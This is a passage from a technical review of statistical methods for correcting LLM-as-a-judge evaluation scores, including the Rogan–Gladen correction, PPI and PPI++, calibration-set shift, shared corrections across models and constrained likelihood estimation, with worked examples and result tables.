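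Human labels are therefore the scarce resource, and Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide them between correct and incorrect answers. The evaluator first labels a pilot sample, such as ten correct and ten incorrect answers, to roughly estimate the judge's error rates. A formula then sets how many of each the full calibration set should contain. If the example judge grades a model with 20% accuracy, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so the formula assigns about 141 of 200 places to incorrect answers. This cuts the calibration part of the variance by about a quarter. However, the evaluator doesn't know whether an answer is correct until a person has labelled it. Unless the evaluator already has a collection of incorrect answers, finding 100 from a model with 95% accuracy takes about 2,000 labels.

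Lee and colleagues also adjust their 95% interval for small samples. If a judge accepts all ten correct answers in a calibration set, its estimated sensitivity is 1, and the estimated variance of that sensitivity is 0. They therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which changes 10 out of 10 to 11 out of 12. They add about two of each to the test count, then truncate the interval to between 0 and 1.

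Truncation can hide evidence that the judge's error rates have changed. Suppose the example judge accepted 30 of 100 incorrect answers during calibration but accepts only 15% of 1,000 test answers. No accuracy can explain this, since even a model that is always wrong should get about 30% of its answers accepted. Before truncation, the entire interval lies below zero. The Python code that Lee and colleagues provide clips the point estimate and both ends of the interval to 0, so it reports an accuracy of exactly 0 with an interval of zero length, which looks like a perfectly precise result. Printing the unclipped values would reveal the conflict between the calibration and test data, as the negative squared masses did for the neutrino experiments.

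### Why the correction is only approximately unbiased

Estimating the judge's error rates introduces a small bias into the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the formula divides by an estimate of J. Underestimating J stretches the result more than overestimating it by the same amount shrinks it. Corrected scores therefore tend to fall too close to the extremes, the opposite of the raw scores' bias toward the middle.

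With the example judge and 100 calibration answers of each kind, this bias is about −0.6 points at an accuracy of 0% and 0.2 points at 100%. The raw score's bias at 0% is 30 points, so the correction is well worth making here, but it may not be with a weak judge and few labels. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate is less biased than the raw score once the calibration set has more than roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. That is about 4 labels at q = 0.8, 30 at q = 0.6 and 110 at q = 0.55. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes a large sample. In a small sample, the estimate of J can be zero, which leaves the formula undefined.

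### How the correction performed

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data from the example judge, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100% and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except when the true accuracy was close to the crossing point of 75%. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy tested.

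The second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The goal was to estimate a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which users prefer its answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers for six older chatbots. Lee and colleagues randomly split the human-labelled pairs into 90% for testing and 10% for calibration, and repeated this 100 times. Raw scores were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 95% to 99%. It may have been this high partly because each test set contained 90% of the same pool of pairs, so the test sets varied little between splits, but the intervals are calculated as if each sample were new.

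The intervals were long, however, at between 18 and 27 percentage points. The longest was for LLaMA-13B, which won only 21% of its comparisons.

This noise can matter more than the bias that the correction removes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the pairs in the calibration set, the raw scores ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the pairs in the calibration set, the corrected scores were right in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%. Gemini 3 Flash was a more biased judge. Its raw scores never ranked the models correctly, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits.

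### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of the labeled answers that humans marked correct. Lee and colleagues work out when this estimate has lower variance than the corrected judge score, assuming both use the same number of human labels and the test set is unlimited.

If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the corrected score can only have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone if q is above about 0.854, and then only for accuracies in a range around 50%. The range is 17% to 83% at q = 0.9 and 6% to 94% at q = 0.95. For a model that is right 99% of the time, or fails on 1% of harmful requests, q would have to be about 0.99. The correction is therefore least useful for the low failure rates that often concern safety evaluators.

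Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early chatbot. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark based on human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. Newer judges might be accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, but each label there is one user's vote, and even an excellent judge can't fully predict an individual's taste.

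This comparison understates how useful AI judges can be, because the corrected score uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the human labels in that set as direct evidence of the model's accuracy, which wastes much of their value.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the human labels differently. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the human average on the calibration set and subtracts the difference:

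estimate = judge's average on the test set − (judge's average on the calibration set − human average on the calibration set)

If the judge accepts 61% of the calibration answers and people accept 50% of them, the judge's rate is 11 percentage points too high. If it accepts 60% of the test answers, the corrected estimate is therefore 60% − 11% = 49%. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator". It needs no assumptions about how the judge errs, but in this basic form the test and calibration sets must be random samples from the same source.

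The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error² = (variance of judge's errors)/m + (variance of judge's verdicts)/n

and m is the number of human labels. With a large test set, the second term almost disappears. The interval is then shorter than one from human labels alone if the judge's errors vary less than the labels themselves. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would do no harm, because PPI subtracts a constant error exactly.

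PPI also works for graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, because it only uses averages. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires estimates of how often the judge confuses each grade with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated a conference with six grades, where the judge favoured the middle ones. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", and the judge gave that grade to about 312. The correction reduced this to about 265. However, if there are many grades, or few examples of some of them, the calibration set may be too small to estimate all the error rates.

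An inaccurate judge can make PPI less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the calibration set)

At λ = 1 this estimate is the PPI estimate, and at λ = 0 it is the human average. The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The variance is lowest when λ equals the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of the verdicts. PPI++ estimates this λ from the data, so its estimate is only approximately unbiased. With enough data, the PPI++ estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

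PPI can still give impossible values. If a model is always right, every human label is "correct", and the PPI estimate is 1 plus the judge's acceptance rate on the test set minus its rate on the calibration set. This estimate is above 1 about half the time. The average of the human labels avoids the problem because perfect labels have no noise at the boundary, which is the exception in the proof by Somekh-Baruch and colleagues. PPI++ also avoids it in this case, because labels that never vary have zero covariance with the judge's verdicts, so λ is zero and the estimate is exactly 1.

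### How the two methods compare

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods when the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. PPI is then exactly unbiased at any sample size, while the Rogan–Gladen correction is only approximately unbiased. They prove that in large samples PPI's variance is never higher than the correction's, and that the two variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. For correct-or-incorrect labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any well-behaved large-sample method can achieve without extra assumptions.

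The next table applies their variance formulas to the example judge, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. It gives the approximate root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Method | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| PPI | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.9 | 1.4 |

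Both correction methods beat the raw score. But at an accuracy of 95%, the human labels alone do much better than PPI or the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ improves only slightly on the labels alone, by setting λ to about 0.2.

Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with 2,000 items and 20, 100 or 200 human labels. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased.

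The next experiment used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and a random 10% of them formed the calibration set. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. For some pairs, the raw score's 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates. PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30.

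Yet even the PPI++ intervals show no benefit from the judges. With 41 to 49 human labels and no judge, the ordinary 90% interval would be at most about 26 points wide, so the evaluators would have done about as well using those labels alone.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for correct-or-incorrect verdicts, no unbiased method can make m human labels worth more than m/(1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge. PPI++ with the best λ reaches this limit as the test set grows. If ρ² is 0.5, for example, a perfectly tuned estimate from 200 labels is as precise as an estimate from 400 labels without a judge.

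They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many outputs it marks. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, which is a real possibility when evaluators use an existing model to judge a new and better one.

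When the model is 95% accurate, the example judge agrees with people on 89% of the answers, so it meets the condition. Its ρ² is only 0.15, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 236 human labels alone.

The same quantity explains why the Rogan–Gladen correction so often loses to human labels alone. The variance of the judge's verdicts, p(1 − p), has two parts. One part, J²θ(1 − θ), arises because the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and its share of the total is ρ². The rest is the judge's inconsistency among answers of the same kind. With an unlimited test set and a random calibration set, the correction's variance is this second part divided by mJ². Substituting ρ² gives

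variance of correction = (1 − ρ²)/ρ² × variance of human labels alone

The correction therefore beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. Under Dorner and colleagues' condition, ρ² is never above 0.5, so the correction can't help evaluators measure a model that makes no more mistakes than the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also checked how much AI judges could reduce the number of human labels needed on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the best possible reduction was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when strong judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

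The judges in these tests are now old, but the theorem applies to new ones whenever its condition holds. The upper limit is higher when a task is easier to judge than to do, for example when the judge can check answers against a reference solution. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth up to 20. The theorem covers only unbiased methods. A method that uses outside knowledge, such as a believable range for the judge's error rates, can do better if that knowledge is right.

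A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that accepts 99% of answers at random will agree with people 94% of the time about a model that is 95% accurate, even though its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. Evaluators deciding whether to use a judge should therefore report its correlation with human labels, or its sensitivity and specificity, as well as its agreement rate.

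### When the calibration set differs from the test set

PPI's advantage depends on the calibration set being a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues point out that it often isn't. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them once and reuse them as new test data arrive. The share of correct answers can then differ between the calibration set and the new data, which is called label shift.

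Label shift biases PPI because the judge's average error depends on the model's accuracy. The example judge overstates an accuracy of θ by 0.3 − 0.4θ. Suppose 75% of the calibration answers are correct, which makes the judge's average error on them zero, but only 50% of the test answers are correct. The judge accepts 60% of the test answers and PPI subtracts nothing, so the estimate is ten points too high. With 200 labels and 1,000 test items, PPI++ would set λ to about 0.5 and give a worse estimate, 67.5%, because it relies more on human labels from the wrong mix of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50%, since the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

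Lee and colleagues confirm this in simulations that keep the test accuracy at 50% and vary the calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compare, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI to some kinds of shift, including label shift. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, their version for label shift uses estimates of how often the predictor confuses one label with another.

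The more important question is whether the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a realistic assumption because evaluators use the same judge and instructions for both. But the judge's error rates also depend on what it is judging. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that corrections that assume fixed error rates can fail under covariate shift, when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and true labels does not.

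For example, suppose the judge rejects 90% of incorrect short answers but only 50% of incorrect long ones. If half of the incorrect calibration answers are short and half are long, the judge's measured specificity is 0.7. If 80% of the incorrect test answers are long, its specificity on the test set falls to 0.58. With a true accuracy of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge then accepts 66% of test answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction, still using 0.7, estimates accuracy at 60%, while PPI with a calibration accuracy of 50% estimates it at 56%. The Rogan–Gladen error is larger here because the correction divides the 6 percentage points of extra acceptances by J, which is 0.6.

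Linder and colleagues propose multicalibration as a remedy. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are correct. A multicalibrated judge's probabilities are also calibrated within groups of inputs, such as long answers or answers about law. The evaluator estimates accuracy by averaging these probabilities over the test set. If they are calibrated within every relevant group, a change in the sizes of the groups doesn't bias the average.

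They prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates under covariate shift. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two real applications, estimating employment rates across US states and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) has since applied the idea to judges that compare pairs of answers, and reports less bias and better performance on five benchmarks.

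Multicalibration assumes that an input with given features is as likely to be correct in the test set as in the calibration set. This conflicts with the assumption behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the features describe only the question, and a new model answers the same questions better than the old one did. The mix of questions hasn't changed, so probabilities learned from the old model's answers will understate the new model's accuracy. Features of the answers themselves may help, but only if they capture what has improved. Linder and colleagues therefore advise that calibration data cover the main features on which the two sets may differ.

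As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and combining the results. This allows the mix of groups and the accuracy within each group to change. It still assumes that the judge's error rates within each group stay the same, and it requires enough human labels for every group.

As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) emphasises, any method that applies calibration results to new data has to assume that some relationship stays the same. The judge's verdicts alone often can't show which relationship has held. If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 66%, the model may have improved, or it may be giving longer answers that the judge wrongly accepts more often. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of methods for recalibrating judges, therefore treats label shift and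 covariate shift as separate hypotheses, which need different corrections.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between these assumptions by collecting new human labels on a random sample of the test outputs, because the new calibration set then matches the test set by design. With enough of these labels, the evaluator can use PPI++ and leave the old calibration set out of the estimate.

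## Comparing two models with one shared correction

To compare two models, an evaluator can label a sample of each model's outputs, but every additional model then needs its own labels. The evaluator can reduce the labelling by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's outputs and using them to correct every model's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this shortcut can make a comparison less accurate than using the raw scores, and can favour the wrong model with apparent confidence.

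### Why evaluators reuse calibration sets

The Rogan–Gladen correction seems well suited to reuse because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If these are the same for every model, a new model needs no new human labels. PPI++, by contrast, needs human labels on the outputs of each model being evaluated.

The shortcut assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. This assumption can fail even if the judge doesn't know which model wrote the answer, because models write differently. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, after controlling for quality. Length may also affect the judge's errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents, whose sensitivity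 was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third, although length may not be the only cause.

### How a mismatch grows

Let models A and B have accuracies θ_A and θ_B, and let the judge accept shares p_A and p_B of their answers. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, false acceptances cancel in a way that leaves

p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

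The raw gap then has the right sign but is too small. The shared correction divides it by J:

estimated gap = (p_A − p_B) / J

Fiedler shows that PPI++ can't avoid this division if it uses one model's labels to evaluate another. The estimate is right on average only if the tuning parameter λ equals 1/J, and PPI++ then gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Dividing by a positive J doesn't change the sign of the gap, so the shared correction can't change which model comes out ahead. If the wrong model is ahead on raw scores, the correction makes the error larger.

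Now suppose the judge's error rates differ between the models, and the calibration labels come from B. Let Δs₁ and Δs₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. Compared with what B's error rates predict, the judge accepts an extra share of A's answers equal to

δ = θ_A × Δs₁ − (1 − θ_A) × Δs₀

The correction mistakes these extra acceptances for higher accuracy and divides them by B's J, so the bias is δ/J.

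Suppose both models are 70% accurate. The judge accepts 90% of B's correct answers, 80% of A's, and 30% of the incorrect answers from either. It therefore accepts 72% of B's answers and 65% of A's, a raw gap of −7 percentage points. The true gap is zero, but the shared correction uses B's J of 0.6 and enlarges the raw gap to −11.7 points. With a J of 0.3, the same δ would give −23 points.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compares this bias with the bias of the raw gap, which is δ − (1 − J) × D, where D is the true gap. The correction removes the shrinkage term, (1 − J) × D, but magnifies δ, so it is most useful when the models differ greatly and most harmful when they are close. If J is 0.3 and the true gap is 5 points, any δ of more than 1.5 points in either direction makes the shared correction more biased than the raw comparison.

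Noise grows as well. As with a single model's score, the division multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 11 at J = 0.3 and 100 at J = 0.1. Uncertainty about J itself adds a second term:

variance ≈ V/(N × J²) + (p_A − p_B)² × U/J⁴

Here N is the number of test questions, V is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdicts on the two models' answers to a question, and U is the variance of the estimate of J. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the raw gap is J times the true gap, so for a given true gap the second term, like the first, grows roughly as 1/J². Giving both models the same questions lowers V because the models tend to succeed and fail together.

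A wrong answer can still look certain despite this extra noise. The correction enlarges the estimate and its standard error by similar factors, so if the raw interval clearly excludes zero, the corrected interval often does too.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons with a true gap of 5 points and measured the mismatch as ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two models. The first simulations fixed ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. Even at moderate J, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap less than 95% of the time, and less often still as J fell. PPI++, which used labels for each model, produced intervals that contained the gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

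The second set fixed J at 0.3 for the first model and raised it for the other. When both models had the same J, the shared correction's assumption held, but the raw comparison was biased, shrinking the 5-point gap to an average of 1.5 points. The correction's bias grew with the difference in J between the models (ΔJ). By ΔJ = 0.3, the correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw comparison.

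These simulations may understate the risk of using one correction for both models. They set sensitivity equal to specificity, so the judge accepts more of the second model's correct answers but fewer of its incorrect ones. These two changes partly offset each other in δ, but in real evaluations their effects can add up.

Calibrating the Rogan–Gladen correction separately for each model removed much of the bias, but it was often too noisy to compete with PPI++.

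### Mathematics and biology on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler then compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and classified whether it led to the correct one. The benchmark's answer key provided the true labels. A random third of the questions, 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology, formed the calibration set.

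The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | ΔJ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
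| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

The next table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 0.3 points in mathematics and 4.8 in biology. "Separate" means each model had its own calibration labels. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many labels as the shared one, while this version of PPI++ used the same total number as the shared one.

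| Method | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
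| Separate PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In mathematics, the intervals from the methods with separate labels all contained the true gap, and the PPI++ estimate was within about a point of it. But the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were almost exactly tied, even though the intervals for ΔJ included zero.

The shared correction did much worse in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, it put Gemma 3, the better model, 33 points behind Qwen, and even the most favourable end of the interval had Gemma 3 19 points behind. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. This difference had already given the raw comparison the wrong sign, and dividing by a J of 0.38 made the error more than twice as large. Gemma 4 also accepted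 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98% of Qwen's, so it did not favour its own family here.

The separate Rogan–Gladen correction avoided a confident mistake only because its intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points. PPI++ relied mostly on the human labels for Gemma 3 because the judges' verdicts on it were barely informative, and Gemma 3 probably did unusually well on the calibration questions. Fiedler used one random split per subject, so chance may explain this overstatement. Chance is unlikely to explain the sign reversal, because the 24-point difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity has a 95% interval of 18 to 31 points.

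### Newer judges and agents

The problem also occurs with larger models and newer judges. Li compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, using GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol as judges. Automated tests showed which patches worked. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase may be sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. But the judges' error rates did change with the agents, and the judges accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable.

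Ameur and colleagues isolated the mismatch by giving the shared correction the judge's exact average error rates. In their partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the correction's bias still reached 24.5 points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials. Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. They also show that running the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make the bias larger or smaller, so it is not a reliable fix.

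### What the checks cost

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and ΔJ for each comparison, both with confidence intervals. A low J is a reason to distrust any corrected estimate, and a ΔJ clearly different from zero is a reason not to share a calibration set. Passing both checks does not prove that sharing is safe.

ΔJ can also miss a large mismatch because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, whereas the bias depends on a weighted difference between them. On MMLU-Pro's engineering questions, Mistral Large was more lenient towards Gemma 3 than towards Qwen, with sensitivity 5.5 points higher and specificity 15.9 points lower. These changes partly cancelled in ΔJ, whose interval included zero, but both raised Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. With the shared correction, Gemma 3's estimated lead was 20.8 points, with an interval of 12.2 to 31.9, when its true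 lead was 1.2. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, or estimate δ directly.

A single accuracy figure for the judge is even less informative. Crayton (2026), *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in responses to six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. The samples were too small to establish that the true rates differed. But in a larger set of 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to a separate AI rater.

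The checks also require labels for every model, which cancels much of the reduction in labeling that made sharing attractive. Even with 430 labels per model in mathematics, the interval for ΔJ with Mistral Large was 27 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 3,100 labels per model. With that many, an evaluator could estimate the gap in accuracy to within about 2 points from the labels alone, without the judge.

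*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a cheaper and more direct check, which is to label 50 to 200 of each model's outputs and test whether the corrected scores match the labels on average. With GPT-5's scores used in place of human labels, one correction worked for three models but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own work were 0.065 too high. The check reliably catches only large errors. With 200 correct-or-incorrect labels, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the check would often miss a bias of 5 points.

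An evaluator with many models could compromise by giving each model its own error rates that vary around a common average, as Gelman and Carpenter did for laboratories. But this also requires labels from several models.

It is easy to check whether a corrected score lies between 0 and 100%, but this check would have missed the worst error in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, with an interval of 0 to 44.4%. Clipping would leave that estimate unchanged, yet the true accuracy was 76.6%, much closer to the raw score of 69.9%.

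Having people label more answers and the judge mark more would not have fixed the estimate either, because with Qwen's error rates in the formula it would still have settled at about 31%. The Rogan–Gladen correction is unbiased only if the error rates in the formula are the judge's actual rates on the model under evaluation, and we can't tell from the estimate whether they are.

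## Limiting the judge's error rates to a believable range

An evaluator with few human labels can only measure a judge's error rates crudely. If 25 labelled outputs include three failures, the measured sensitivity must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind propose keeping the error rates within a believable range. They accept some bias in exchange for lower variance.

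### Why an unconstrained estimate can drift

The method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Here those values are the failure rate θ, the judge's sensitivity s, and its false positive rate f, which is 1 minus its specificity. As before, a positive is a failure.

A human-labelled output belongs to one of four groups. It may be a failure that the judge flags (probability θs), a failure that the judge passes (θ(1 − s)), an acceptable output that the judge flags ((1 − θ)f), or an acceptable output that the judge passes ((1 − θ)(1 − f)). For an output that only the judge has marked, the probability of a flag is q = f + (s − f)θ. Multiplying the probabilities of all the outputs gives the likelihood, and its logarithm is

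a log(θs) + b log(θ(1 − s)) + c log((1 − θ)f) + d log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + F log q + P log(1 − q)

where a, b, c and d count the outputs in the four groups, and F and P count the flags and passes on the remaining outputs.

Without limits on s and f, the resulting estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, but it can be unreliable when human labels are scarce. Thousands of verdicts determine the flag rate q precisely, but they can't determine the failure rate, s and f separately. A flag rate of 13% fits a failure rate of 10% if the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. It also fits a failure rate of 5% if the sensitivity is the same but the false positive rate is 9.2%, and a failure rate of 13% if the judge is perfect. Only human labels make it possible to distinguish these cases. Shen and colleagues argue that with only a handful of labels, the estimated error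 rates can become implausible, which distorts the estimated failure rate.

### How the constrained method works

The constrained method has three steps:

1. Start with a uniform prior for each error rate and update it with the human labels.
2. Take the interval that holds 75% of each posterior as the limits for that rate.
3. Search for the values of θ, s and f that maximise the likelihood within the limits.

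Suppose 25 labelled outputs include three failures, and the judge flags all three and none of the 22 acceptable outputs. The limits are then about 59% and 97% for its sensitivity, and about 0.6% and 8.6% for its false positive rate.

The search uses projected gradient ascent. It starts from the rates in the human-labelled sample and repeatedly moves all three values a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. If a step takes a value past its limit, the algorithm resets it to the limit. Unlike clipping a finished estimate, this lets θ keep adjusting to the data after s or f reaches its limit. In the simulations, the results stabilised after about 200 steps.

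A judge's error rates may also depend on how confident it is. The stratified version therefore uses the judge's confidence scores to divide the outputs into equal-sized groups, usually three. It estimates θ, s and f separately in each group, with separate limits, and averages the failure rates. It also assigns more human labels to groups where the judge's scores suggest more uncertainty. For example, a group with an average predicted failure probability of 50% gets about 2.3 times as many labels as one with an average of 5%.

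### Limits from the same labels and limits from outside

An earlier workshop version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, describes the limits as side information from known bounds on the judge's performance. In the later paper, they come from human labels that the likelihood already includes, so they add only the very little information that the uniform prior contributes. In the example above, the prior rules out a sensitivity of 100%.

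These limits mainly change how the estimator reconciles its two data sets when they conflict. Suppose the judge flags fewer of the remaining outputs than the human-labelled sample would predict. The sample may have contained too many failures by chance, or it may have made the judge look too quick to flag. An estimator without limits adjusts the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates to fit the data. Limits restrict how far the error rates can move, so the estimator has to adjust the failure rate to account for the rest of the difference. This helps if the sample's share of failures was misleading, but hurts if the judge's error rates in the sample were.

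In large samples, limiting the error rates should bring no net gain, because the unconstrained estimator, like PPI++, already has the lowest variance possible without extra assumptions. Any gain must come from small samples, where that result doesn't apply, and even there it can be small. In one simulation by Shen and colleagues, the true failure rate was 50% and the judge marked 10,000 outputs, getting 90% right. The constrained estimate had a mean squared error of 0.0034 with 25 human labels, 0.0018 with 50 and 0.0010 with 100. Their large-sample formula for the unconstrained estimator gives almost the same values of 0.0036, 0.0018 and 0.0009.

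Correct knowledge from outside the data is far more valuable, but an incorrect belief can do lasting damage.

### The cost of a wrong constraint

Shen and colleagues analyse the strictest kind of limit, which fixes each error rate at a single value. Let e_s and e_f be the amounts by which the fixed sensitivity and false positive rate exceed the true ones. If these errors are small, their result for the bias can be rearranged as

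bias ≈ −w × (θ × e_s + (1 − θ) × e_f) / J

With n human labels and N outputs that only the judge has marked, w is Nρ²/(n + Nρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. When N is large, w is close to 1, and the bias is about what the Rogan–Gladen correction would have with the same wrong rates. The mean squared error is approximately

MSE ≈ bias² + θ(1 − θ)/(n + Nρ²)

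The second term shrinks as both data sets grow, but the bias remains. The unconstrained estimator has almost no bias in large samples, and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

For example, suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the judge grades 10,000 outputs with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. An evaluator wrongly assumes a fixed false positive rate of 7%. The next table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points, calculated from the formulas.

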